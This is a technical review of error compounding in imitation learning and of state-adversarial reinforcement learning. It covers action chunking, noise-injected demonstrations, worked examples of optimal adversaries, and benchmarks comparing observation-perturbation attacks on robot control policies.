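The proof relies on two machines that the demonstrations can't tell apart and that need different corrections. Setting a parameter in the construction to 1/2 gives a concrete pair, with state variables x and y and actions u and w. Primes mark the values one step later:

Machine 1: x′ = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, y′ = −0.75x + w

Machine 2: x′ = −0.875x + 0.75y + u, y′ = w

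Left alone, both machines come to rest. On machine 1, x would grow by itself, but its coupling to y restrains it.

The demonstrations near the resting point all start with x = 0, and the expert keeps it there. They show only that the expert cancels the effect of y, using u = −0.75y on both machines. A smooth copy must therefore act roughly as u = ax − 0.75y near the resting point, where a is its response to nonzero x, which the demonstrations never show. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + a on machine 1 and by a − 0.875 on machine 2. Setting a = −1.5 brings x to zero in one step on machine 1 but multiplies it by −2.375 on machine 2. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes the magnitude of x grow by about 19% per step on both machines.

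Doing nothing would have been safe, but it wouldn't have copied the expert's response to y. By copying that response, the learner removes the coupling that kept machine 1 stable, so the policy fails once x moves slightly off zero. In the proof, a small learning error elsewhere in the task moves x, but a single misreading would have the same effect.

A policy with memory or a clock can avoid this problem. For example, a policy that alternates between a = −1.5 and a = 0.875 brings x to zero within two steps on either machine. In simulations of the full construction, the execution cost of a cloned policy rose during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better over longer runs, because the machine was stable without control.

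### Looking less often

Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict several actions from one observation and execute some or all of them before taking another. In a 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues proved that action chunking prevents errors from compounding exponentially if the machine is stable without feedback.

The reason is easiest to see in a simplified version. Suppose that one look, with the reaction it causes, enlarges a displacement at most G times, and that the machine by itself shrinks it by a factor ρ per step. After a chunk of ℓ steps, the displacement has changed by at most Gρ^ℓ, which is below 1 once

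ℓ > ln G / ln(1/ρ).

With G = 10 and ρ = 0.9, 22 steps are enough. The theorem's condition has the same logarithmic form. The theorem also requires the policy to be stable on the dynamics it implicitly assumes, although these needn't match the real ones. When both requirements hold, the total squared deviation from the expert's trajectory is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the episode.

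The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a policy that predicts a long chunk of actions but executes only the first before observing again. In a simulated task of hanging a tool on a frame, executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate. That robot had a low-level controller that tracked the commanded hand positions, which provided the stability the theorem requires. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had no such controller, and chunking ruined its performance. If a robot's sensor is unreliable, chunking means fewer false readings reach the policy, but each one that does affects a whole chunk of actions.

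Stability may not be the main reason chunking works in practice. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) matched chunking's performance with policies that don't use it, including ones that choose each action from an older observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) suggests that chunking partly makes up for missing history, since its advantage shrinks when the policy is given a longer history.

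### Showing the policy how to recover

The other remedy is to change the demonstrations. In DAgger, an established method, researchers run the learned policy, have the expert give the right action for each state it reached, add these answers to the training data and train again. Zhang and colleagues showed that a single round of data collection can be enough. They add random noise to the expert's commands before the machine executes them, but record the clean commands. The noise pushes the machine off course in the same directions as action errors would, and the recordings then show the expert bringing it back.

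When noise is added to the expert's commands in half the demonstrations, the squared deviation grows at most in proportion to the episode's length. This holds if the dynamics and policies are smooth and the expert stabilises the machine, even if the machine is unstable on its own. The clean runs matter because noise shifts a nonlinear system's average path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs keeps an error that more data can't remove. Recording the noisy commands as if the expert had intended them was catastrophic on HalfCheetah. Simchowitz and colleagues had earlier found that plain behaviour cloning also avoids exponential growth if the expert's own trajectories already spread widely enough around their usual path.

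*How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (Smith, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested a network on balancing poles on carts of unknown mass and length, given 50 steps of uncontrolled motion. The network stabilised 86% of the test systems when it was trained on expert demonstrations in which random disturbances knocked the system off balance, but only 5% when it was trained on undisturbed demonstrations.

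### Does looking again correct an error?

Zhang and colleagues assumed one rate of shrinkage for the whole machine. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured the rate state by state in twelve simulated tasks, such as lifting a block, making coffee and opening a drawer. Six tasks each had their own diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample. Four kitchen tasks used GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose robot model. The other two had no policy and were used only for tests without feedback.

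At each state, Goyal changed one action by about as much as the policy's typical prediction error and measured how far the run moved from an undisturbed one. In the open-loop test, the robot replayed the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop test, the policy received a new observation at every step, and the disturbed and undisturbed runs used the same random draws so that they differed only because of the injected error. Goyal called a state stable if the gap shrank at a rate that would at least halve it over the measurement window, and unstable if it grew at a rate that would at least double it. In both cases, the rate also had to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

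The open-loop results for recorded demonstrations on four of the tasks were as follows. The remaining states had no clear trend.

| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 0.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 69.7% |
| Hang a tool | 1.4% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 65.6% |
| Make coffee | 5.5% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 42.0% |
| Move an item to a cabinet | 0.1% | 5.9% | 0.8% | 84.7% |

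Errors typically grew fast for a few steps and then levelled off, which is why so many more states look unstable over the shorter window. Over 24 steps, most errors neither doubled nor halved. This is roughly what to expect if the commands are relative movements, because a displaced gripper that repeats the same movements follows a parallel path. These tasks therefore showed little sign of the steady shrinkage that the chunking theorem assumes.

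Even when the policy received a new observation at every step, Goyal found only 3 to 88 confidently stable states per task, against hundreds that were not. This feedback often stopped an error from growing quickly, but almost never made a growing error shrink.

Frequent feedback can even make drift worse. The policies had learned from demonstrations without deliberate disturbances, so they had little guidance on what to do after a deviation. Each time a policy observes an unfamiliar state, it may react wrongly, as in the two-machine example, where the copy's reaction to x caused the instability. Goyal adds that very short chunks might repeatedly expose the robot to the early burst of error growth. The measurements can't confirm this, because each run contained only one injected error. The closed-loop test was also harsh on the diffusion policies, which produce eight actions at a time but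 had to replan after every action in this test.

### When the object's position is wrong

Goyal injected errors into actions. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) studied false readings instead, in two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg (Square) and moving a can (Can). For each task, Malili trained diffusion policies and simpler feedforward networks on 200 human demonstrations. Malili added fresh Gaussian noise to the object's position in every training observation, but kept readings of the robot's own position and the recorded actions accurate.

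People steer the gripper toward the object, so in the demonstrations the gripper's position is itself a clue to where the object is. Malili calls this clue the proprioceptive anchor, after proprioception, the sensing of one's own body. A trained policy acts as if it started from the anchor's estimate and moved only a fraction α of the way toward the reading:

α = V / (V + s²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the reading noise and V is the variance of the anchor's error. For diffusion policies on Can, the anchor's error was about 6.9 mm. With 12 mm of noise, α = 47.6 / (47.6 + 144), or about 0.25, so a reading that is 10 mm off should change the estimate by only 2.5 mm.

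Malili measured α, a per-step, open-loop sensitivity, by shifting the reading at states from the demonstrations and comparing the change in action with that of a policy trained on clean readings. Before each test, Malili wrote down the predictions and the rule for judging them. The first attempt took V from statistical models of the demonstrations, which put the anchor's error near 30 mm. It failed, predicting α = 0.86 for Square when the diffusion policies showed 0.23. Malili then inferred V from policies trained with 12 mm of noise and used it to predict α at other noise levels. All ten predictions fell within the preset tolerances, with an average error of 0.025.

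The formula could also fit a policy that overestimates the noise and leans toward the object's average position. Such a policy would misplace objects even with perfect readings, but the measured bias was far smaller than it would produce.

### Why the protection disappears in the closed loop

Malili next ran the policies with the object's reported position off by 10 mm throughout each episode. The policy now controls the gripper, so the gripper's position reflects the policy's own earlier estimates. Until the gripper touches the object, every input is exactly what it would be if the object really were at the reported position. A policy that can find a displaced object will therefore go to the reported position and miss by 10 mm, although an α of 0.25 might suggest a miss of only 2.5 mm.

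The error builds up in a simplified policy that starts with the correct position as its anchor and uses its previous estimate as the anchor at each later look. With α = 0.25 and a constant 10 mm offset, the estimate is off by 2.5 mm after one look, 4.4 mm after two, 7.6 mm after five and 9.4 mm after ten.

Fast noise is different because its errors partly cancel. The average of nine independent readings with 12 mm of noise is typically off by 4 mm, but if all nine readings are 10 mm too far left, so is their average. Policies trained on clean readings also averaged over several observations, probably because they executed actions in chunks, so this effect is not specific to the anchor.

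Malili measured closed-loop sensitivity as the shift in where the gripper first tried to close, relative to a policy trained on clean readings. Of 24 noise-trained policies, 15 were competent enough and had a low enough α for a fair test. In all 15, closed-loop sensitivity was higher than α, so none kept its open-loop protection, though for one the margin was within the statistical uncertainty. The stricter prediction was that every policy would follow the offset fully. Eight did, the other seven followed it partly, and Malili recorded the verdict as mixed.

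Malili later checked the three feedforward networks among those seven and found no real protection. When the actual object moved by 10 mm, the networks followed it only 60–81% of the way, so they responded only partly to true and false displacements alike. Malili did not run this check on the four diffusion policies, which may have kept some protection. The evidence also comes from only two simulated tasks, with artificial noise and two training runs per setting. The policies received the object's coordinates as numbers, whereas a camera's errors depend on viewpoint and on what blocks the view.

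Low open-loop sensitivity came at a price even when the readings were perfect, as the diffusion policies on Can show:

| Training noise | Predicted α | Measured α | Success with perfect readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.542 | 0.527 | 88% |
| 9 mm | 0.359 | 0.354 | 76% |
| 12 mm | used to infer V | 0.25 | 65% |
| 18 mm | 0.133 | 0.137 | 38% |
| 24 mm | 0.082 | 0.087 | 22% |

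The policy that reacts least to a false reading at a single step is the worst at the task, much like the one-variable loop with k = 0.05. For the 9 mm and 18 mm policies, Malili predicted success from α before running any episodes, and both predictions were within 3 percentage points. The training noise alone predicts success equally well, so the test doesn't show that a low α causes the failures. With 12 mm of fresh noise at every step, none of the noise-trained groups of diffusion policies beat the clean-trained ones on average, although the feedforward networks gained 17 to 30 percentage points on Square.

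## What does the state-adversarial MDP prove?

Malili's misreadings, a fixed offset and random noise, did not depend on how the policy would react to them. The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) describes the opposite case, in which an adversary who knows the policy picks the most harmful misreading at every step. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues defined it by six parts:

(S, A, B, R, p, γ).

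S is the set of states, A the set of actions, R the reward, p the transition probabilities and γ the discount factor. The only new element is B, where B(s) is the set of states that the adversary may show the policy when the true state is s, such as every state within ε of s. The adversary is a function ν that picks one of them, so in state s the policy acts on ν(s). The reward and the next state still depend on the true state and the action.

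### The strongest adversary

Fix a policy π and write Ṽ(s) for its expected return from s when the adversary makes that return as low as possible. Then

Ṽ(s) = min Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)],

where the minimum runs over all readings ŝ in B(s). For each reading, the formula takes the policy's action probabilities at ŝ but works out their consequences from s. Ṽ appears on both sides, so one solves the equation by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side again and again. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 690 passes cut the error a thousandfold.

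Finding the strongest adversary of a fixed policy is itself an ordinary MDP. The adversary's state is the true state s, its action is the reading ŝ, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. The next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a). By standard results about MDPs, a strongest adversary exists, it needs neither memory nor randomness, and the same adversary is the worst from every starting state. It also plans ahead, because the term γṼ(s′) includes the damage it can do later. Researchers have since trained attackers by reinforcement learning on this basis.

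### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the model with three states in a ring. In each state the policy can stay or move to the next, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. Moving out of state 1 earns a reward of 1, and so does staying in state 2 or state 3. The other actions earn nothing. The adversary may show the policy any state in place of the true one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100.

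| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3, clean readings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with probability 10%, attacked | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The first five rows are Zhang and colleagues' figures, and the last follows from the same equation.

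The policy in the first row is perfect without the adversary, but it takes the wrong action every time if the adversary shows it state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. The same can happen to six of the eight deterministic policies. They stay after some readings and move after others, so the adversary can trigger either action in any state. The other two ignore the readings, and the better of them earns only 33.7 from state 1, where choosing each action by coin toss earns 50.

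In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any random one from every state. Here the adversary can make the readings worthless, so the policy must use the same rule in all three states, and a random rule sometimes takes the action each state requires. Always staying beats the coin flip from states 2 and 3, where it earns 100, but no deterministic policy matches the coin flip from all three states.

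The adversary cannot reduce the coin-tossing policy's return because the policy behaves the same way whatever it observes. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) proved that such constant policies lose no return under any observation noise, in any environment. Some other policies also lose no return, for example one that noise only switches between two equally good actions. But a policy that loses nothing can still perform poorly, as the always-moving policy does by earning a third of the maximum possible return.

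### No policy is best from every state

To earn 100 from state 2, a memoryless policy must stay put after every reading the adversary could show it, including "state 1". It therefore never leaves state 1 either, and earns nothing from there, while flipping the coin earns 50. So no memoryless policy is best from all three states, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a memoryless policy that is best from every state.

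The best policy depends on where the episode starts. If it starts in state 2, the best policy is to always stay. If it starts in state 1, the best policy is to move with a probability of about 10% at each step, because the adversary can show the same reading forever, which forces any memoryless policy to use the same action probabilities throughout.

The result holds even if the sensor can confuse only two states with each other. Suppose that the adversary can swap only states 1 and 2, so the policy always recognises state 3. Earning 100 from state 2 still requires a policy that gets stuck in state 1. However, a policy that moves on whenever the sensor reads state 1 or 2, and stays in state 3, earns 99.01, 99 and 100 from the three states. These returns are all within 1% of the maximum. The theorem rules out a policy that is exactly optimal from every state, but a nearly optimal one may still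 exist.

### How much return can an attack take?

Zhang and colleagues also bounded the damage. For any policy, the largest loss in expected return over all starting states is at most

α · max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max.

The maximum is over all states s and all allowed readings ŝ, and R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if the policy gives the same action probabilities at s and ŝ, and 1 if no action has a positive probability at both.

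The exact formula for lost return, a discounted sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the perturbed run, leads to such a bound in two steps. At any one step, the misreading lowers the expected Q-value by at most D times the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, and that gap is at most 2R_max/(1 − γ). The discount weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). The total loss is therefore at most

2R_max · D / (1 − γ)².

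At γ = 0.99 this is 20,000R_max · D. The constant in the paper is 19,802 because the proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term. The error changes the bound by 1% and does not affect the argument.

The size of the constant is a bigger problem. Every return lies between −100R_max and 100R_max, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200R_max. Once D exceeds 0.01, the bound is larger than this maximum possible loss. If a policy draws its steering command from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, D passes 0.01 as soon as a misreading shifts the average command by 0.025σ. For a deterministic policy, D is either 0 or 1, so changing the action in a single state makes the bound useless.

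The proof is not to blame. Imagine a robot that earns R_max at every step until it takes one fatal action, after which it loses R_max at that step and every later one. With clean readings it never takes that action, and under attack it takes it with probability δ per step. The attack then costs

200δ / (1 − 0.99(1 − δ)) · R_max.

At δ = 0.0001 this is 1.9804R_max, against a bound of 2R_max (and slightly more than the printed constant allows). At δ = 0.01 it is about 100R_max, against a bound of 200R_max. No bound that uses only γ, R_max and D could be much tighter, because it must hold for this robot. The bound for incrementally stable loops was far smaller because it used the rate at which displacements fade, whereas this one assumes nothing about whether the loop recovers from a wrong action.

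The bound still has uses. If D is 0, it proves that the attack has no effect, as with the coin. It is also much more informative when measured values replace worst-case ones. If the Q-values of the available actions never differ by more than 2 in any state, a D of 0.01 can reduce the return by at most 100 × 0.01 × 2 = 2 units. Even without measurements, the bound is informative whenever D is below 1 − γ, so it covers larger values of D in tasks with a short horizon (up to 0.1 at γ = 0.9). It also gives a reason to penalise D during training, which is how Zhang and colleagues built their defence.

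### What the assumptions leave out

The SA-MDP assumes an adversary with no memory that applies the same rule throughout the episode. If the policy is also memoryless, giving the adversary memory would not let it do more damage.

The fixed set B(s) is more restrictive because it cannot express a cap on the episode's total perturbation. This is easy to fix for the adversary, whose problem remains an ordinary MDP when the remaining budget is added to its state. B(s) also lets the reading jump from one extreme to the other between steps, so the model is too pessimistic for persistent errors such as those from a bent camera bracket.

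The restriction to memoryless policies matters most. In the three-state example, if the episode always starts in state 1, a policy with a clock can ignore every reading, move once, and then stay forever. It earns 100, while the best memoryless policy earns 60.7.

### Partial observation and memory

If the adversary's rule were fixed and known, the problem would be a partially observable MDP. Jarne Ornia and colleagues treat it roughly this way, describing the noise by the probability T(y | x) of reading y in state x. The adversary is the special case in which one reading has probability 1 in each state.

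A policy designed for a known adversary rule can counteract it. In the attack on the three-state ring, the adversary shows "2" in state 1 and "1" in the other two states. A policy designed for this rule moves after reading "2", stays after reading "1", and earns 100 from every starting state. The adversary would then switch to another rule. The main difference between the two models is that in an SA-MDP, the adversary chooses its rule after the policy is fixed, so the designer has to prepare for every possible rule.

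Memory helps because the physics limits which states can come next. Suppose again that only states 1 and 2 look alike. A policy that has just recognised state 3 and moved on must be in state 1, whatever the sensor shows next. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tests a method that applies this reasoning at every step. The method keeps a set of possible true states and removes those that could not have produced the latest reading. It then picks the action whose worst Q-value over the remaining states is highest, and replaces each of those states with the states that the action could lead to.

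On two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, most of the protection came from applying this worst-case rule while the policy was running. Training with the ordinary learning target and then dropping the rule produced a policy about as robust as standard Q-learning. On the grid world with discrete cells, the rule was too cautious when nobody was attacking, because the set rarely shrank to a single state.

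Zhang and colleagues had left open whether a policy with memory could be best from every starting state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, used the same three-state example to prove that in some cases no such policy exists. A policy must move at once to earn 100 from state 1 but stay to earn 100 from state 2. The adversary can show it the same first reading in both states, and it has no earlier readings to tell them apart.

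They also proved that a best policy with memory exists once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed. For example, if an episode is equally likely to start in any of the three states, the best policy is to always stay, which earns 66.7 on average. Designers often know roughly how episodes begin, so the lack of one policy that is best from every starting state is less serious than it sounds.

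To measure how much memory helps, Kaplowitz and colleagues computed near-exact solutions for a short, 12-decision version of the Atari game Freeway. From the game's standard start, a fixed sequence of actions was optimal whatever the screen showed, so an observation attack would have had no effect. They therefore started the game in one of two states with equal probability. The two screens were similar enough that the adversary could make one look like the other with a budget of about 2.7 brightness steps per pixel, if spread evenly.

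The expected return was 0.857 without an attack, about 0.759 under attack when neither side had memory, and 0.817 under attack when both did, so memory recovered about 59% of the loss. These figures come from one short game with two starting states, and the gain could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But memory can never lower the return a policy can guarantee, because the policy can always ignore its memory, and an adversary gains nothing from memory against a memoryless policy.

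### Why defending is harder than attacking

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, compared how much computation the attacker and defender each need. Their attacker can tamper with any combination of the true state, the observation, the action and the reward. For a fixed policy, the attacker's problem is again an MDP, with each time step split into a separate stage for each kind of tampering. This MDP is only polynomially larger than the original, so an attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time. An attacker who does not know the environment can learn an optimal attack from a polynomial number of interactions.

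Polynomial here means polynomial in the number of states and observations. That number is manageable for a grid world, but an Atari policy's input consists of 28,224 eight-bit numbers, so it has 256 to the power 28,224 possible values. Attackers have to use approximations against such policies.

Finding even an approximately optimal defence against false observations is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can exist unless P equals NP. The proof starts with any partially observable MDP in which each state s produces one definite reading o(s), and lets B(s) contain only that reading. The adversary then has no choice to make, so defending against it means solving the partially observable MDP, which earlier work had shown to be NP-hard for memoryless policies.

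A standard construction shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with a logical formula made of clauses, such as "x or not y", all of which must be true. An episode checks the clauses one after another and gives a reward of 1 only if every clause passes. In each state, the policy reads the name of a variable and answers "true" or "false". A deterministic memoryless policy must give the same answer whenever it reads the same name, so its return is 1 if its answers satisfy the whole formula and 0 otherwise. Finding a good policy therefore means solving the formula, and a nearly optimal policy is no easier to find because no returns lie between 0 and 1.

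The hardness therefore comes from states that look alike to the policy, and it would remain even if the adversary made no decisions. When the adversary can tamper with everything except the observation, the policy always sees the true state. McMahan and colleagues proved that an optimal defence for a fixed-length episode can then be computed in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step.

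The evidence is slightly weaker for random policies, which did well in the three-state ring. The results that McMahan and colleagues cite show that finding the best random memoryless policy exactly is NP-hard, but the result on approximation concerns deterministic ones.

NP-hardness also describes the worst cases, and particular problems can be easy. In one experiment, the policy had to cross a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava, and the attacker could act only in two unmonitored areas. The ordinary policy scored 3 without an attack and −100 when false observations led it into the lava. The defended policy took a route between the two areas and still scored 3 under the strongest attack. It was robust at the trajectory level because it avoided the states where its readings could be false, so it did not need per-step robustness there.

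General solutions still take a long time to compute. On randomly generated problems, the method Kaplowitz and colleagues used took 52 seconds on average for 8 steps and 2,200 seconds for a problem with 10 steps.

### When the right action stays the same

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that the missing optimal policy is rarely a problem in practice. Their intrinsic SA-MDP allows a false reading only if it leaves the best action unchanged:

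B*(s) = {ŝ in B(s) : argmax Q*(ŝ, a) = argmax Q*(s, a)}.

Here Q* is the Q-function of the optimal policy with clean readings, and argmax gives the action or actions with the highest value. Under this assumption, the optimal policy takes a correct action after every allowed reading, so attacks don't affect its return. No policy can get a higher return under attack than the optimal policy gets without one. The optimal policy is therefore also the best robust policy from every state, and robustness requires no loss of clean performance.

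The assumption is most convincing for images. Changing every pixel in a frame of Pong by one brightness step does not hide where the ball is or which way the paddle should move. The original model treats a false observation as some other state of the game, but the game usually would not show the altered frame in any other state. The frame still contains all the information the policy needs, so a wrong action is due to an error in the network.

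Li and colleagues attribute such mistakes to how networks are trained. Standard training reduces the average error in the Q-values, which allows large errors in narrow regions. They construct a task and a Q-function whose average distance from Q* can be made arbitrarily small. The Q-function chooses badly in very few states, but every state is within ε of one of them. If the largest error is small, only states near where the chosen action changes remain vulnerable. On four Atari games, networks trained to reduce the largest errors scored nearly the same with and without a ten-step gradient attack. That attack picks each perturbation for its immediate effect, so the result does not show what an attacker that plans ahead could do.

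The argument is weaker on how often the assumption fails. Li and colleagues prove that the exceptions lie within ε of a tie between actions or of a jump in Q*. They call these states rare and put their total volume at about ε to the power d in a space of d dimensions. That estimate holds if ties occur only at a finite number of points. But if Q* is continuous and the best action differs between two regions, every path between them must contain a tie, so ties normally form a surface. In an eight-dimensional unit cube with ε = 0.01, the states within ε of a flat surface across the middle fill 2% of the volume, while those within ε of a single point fill about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it.

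The volume of these states also does not reliably show how often a feedback loop visits them. A car that can only steer left or right spends most of its time near the centre of the lane, which is where it switches between the two.

Mistakes near a tie lose little return, though, because the actions are almost equally good there. If each Q*(·, a) changes by at most L per unit of distance, taking the best action for a reading within ε of the true state lowers the expected return by at most 2Lε at each step. The total loss is then at most 2Lε/(1 − γ), even if the best action changes. This supports the idea behind the intrinsic SA-MDP in smooth tasks. The argument fails where Q* jumps, for instance where a few centimetres determine whether a car clears a wall.

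The theory assumes a finite set of actions, which is a more basic difficulty. With a continuous action such as a steering angle, the best choice usually changes with every small displacement, so B*(s) may contain little besides s itself. Li and colleagues also apply their training method to simulated robots with continuous actions, but the theorem does not cover that case.

In the three-state ring, the assumption stops the adversary from confusing state 1 with the other two states, the confusion that caused all the problems. Whether a real error stays within that limit depends on the sensor. Faint noise on a clear image usually stays within it. But a satellite position that is off by 20 cm is a plausible reading of a different place, and if the right action there is different, the policy can't detect the mistake from the reading.

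## How much worse is an attacker who plans over the whole episode?

Finding the most damaging false readings for a fixed policy means solving a separate MDP, which nobody can do exactly for a walking robot or an Atari game. Published attacks approximate the solution, and the simpler ones ignore the rest of the episode. In 2021 tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an attacker who changed each action as much as possible reduced an undefended policy's return by 55%. An attacker trained on whole episodes reduced the return by 95% under the same perturbation limit.

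### Attacks that take one step at a time

The simplest attack adds random noise. The attacker draws an error between −ε and ε for each reading and doesn't need to know anything about the policy.

When the policy picks from a short list of actions, the attacker can make the best action as unlikely as possible. If a* is the action the policy prefers in the true state s, the attacker looks for the reading ŝ within budget that minimises

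π(a* | ŝ).

Huang and colleagues did this in 2017 with a single gradient step, and later papers call the attack MinBest. It ignores which action replaces a*.

For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues proposed the maximal action difference attack (MAD) in their 2020 paper. The attacker picks the reading that most changes the policy's distribution over actions. If the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with average μ(s) and fixed covariance Σ, this means maximising

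(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)),

which is the squared shift in the average action, with more weight on the parts of the action that the policy varies least. At ŝ = s both this expression and its gradient are zero, so the attacker adds random noise to get the search started.

A big change in action can be harmless, so a better-informed attacker minimises the Q-value of the action instead:

Q(s, π(ŝ)).

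The policy receives the false reading, but the Q-function receives the true state, because that is where the action takes effect. An earlier version of this attack used the false state in both places, and correcting this made the attack more successful. PPO, the algorithm behind many robot policies, learns a value function V but no Q-function, so attackers searched for the reading with the lowest V(ŝ). That value measures how bad the false state would be if it were real, rather than how bad the resulting action is in the true state. On a two-legged walker, this attack reduced the return from 4,620 to 4,589, while random noise reduced it to 4,480.

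The same paper's remedy is the Robust Sarsa attack. The attacker watches the policy run and learns its Q-function by moving each estimate Q(s, a) toward the reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state and action. A penalty discourages estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly, since false dips in the Q-function would lead the attacker to useless perturbations. The attacker then minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)) as before.

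Robust Sarsa looks further ahead than MAD because it uses a Q-value, which covers the rest of the episode. But that value is calculated as if every later reading will be clean, so the attacker never uses one false reading to set up another.

### The trap they miss

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where going straight leads to a return of 10. A misreading within the attacker's budget can make it steer 40 degrees left, onto a safe detour worth 6, or 10 degrees right, onto a path beside a ledge. The ledge path is worth 9 if the robot reads its position correctly, but a second misreading there, also within budget, sends it over the edge for a return of −100. No misreading on the other two routes lowers the return.

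MAD sends the robot on the detour because the detour changes the action by 40 degrees and the ledge changes it by only 10. An attacker that minimises the Q-value also picks the detour, because its Q-value is 6 and the ledge's is 9. The planning attacker works backwards and finds that the worst return from the ledge is −100. The three options at the junction are then worth 10, 6 and −100, so it chooses the ledge, although that first mistake by itself lowers the return by only 1.

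In the adversary's MDP, choosing the reading with the lowest Q-value amounts to one round of policy iteration, starting from an adversary that never interferes. Policy iteration alternates between computing a policy's values and improving the policy. A second round would find the trap here, because the recomputed values would include the attack on the ledge. Longer traps can take more rounds.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result in a gridworld. The policy was a lookup table, optimal for clean readings, that walked to a target worth +1 while avoiding traps worth −1. The adversary could show it any cell next to its true position. The best adversary made it walk into a trap repeatedly without ever reaching the target. The policy used no neural network, so a network's sensitivity can't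 explain this failure.

### Training the attacker

For larger problems, the same paper trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, a method that later papers call SA-RL. A second neural network reads the true state and outputs a change Δ for every sensor reading. The attacker clips s + Δ to the budget, the policy acts on the result, and the attacker learns to minimise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,

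where every rₜ depends on all the false readings up to that point. The attacker needs no gradients from the policy. It only has to run it and record the rewards.

SA-RL becomes difficult when there are many readings, because the attacker has to learn a separate change for each. Hopper has 11 readings, a four-legged robot called Ant has 111, and a typical Atari policy has 28,224. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the job in two. In their attack, PA-AD, a "director" trained by reinforcement learning chooses the mistake, and an "actor" computes a false reading that causes it. With a short list of actions, the director names a target action â and the actor maximises

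π(â | ŝ) − max π(a | ŝ),

where the maximum runs over all actions other than â. With continuous actions, the actor minimises the distance between π(ŝ) and â. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the director has a far smaller choice to learn. The price is that the actor needs the policy's gradients, which makes PA-AD a white-box attack.

In principle, splitting the attacker into a director and an actor does not weaken the attack, because a false reading affects the world only through the policy's action. Sun and colleagues proved that a perfect director and actor together form a strongest adversary. For policies that choose actions randomly, they also proved that the actor should push the action probabilities as far as the budget allows in the director's direction. If the probabilities at one state move along a straight line, the return steadily rises or falls, so it is lowest at an end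 of the line. In practice, the actor takes one gradient step and the director's training is imperfect, so PA-AD is not guaranteed to find the strongest attack, and neither is SA-RL.

### Five attacks at the same budget

Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on PPO policies with no defence. The figures are average returns over 50 episodes.

| Robot | Readings | ε | Clean | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
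|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

MAD changes the action as much as possible at each state, apart from flaws in its search. The further 1,250 points that Hopper loses under PA-AD must therefore come from which mistakes the robot makes and where they lead, rather than from bigger mistakes at single steps. Judging by Robust Sarsa, about 620 of those points come from choosing mistakes by how much they would lower the score if later readings were clean, and about 630 from planning the later perturbations as well. For Ant, planning accounts for about 2,850 of the 4,340 extra points lost. This split is approximate because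 Robust Sarsa relies on a learned Q-function, which may be wrong.

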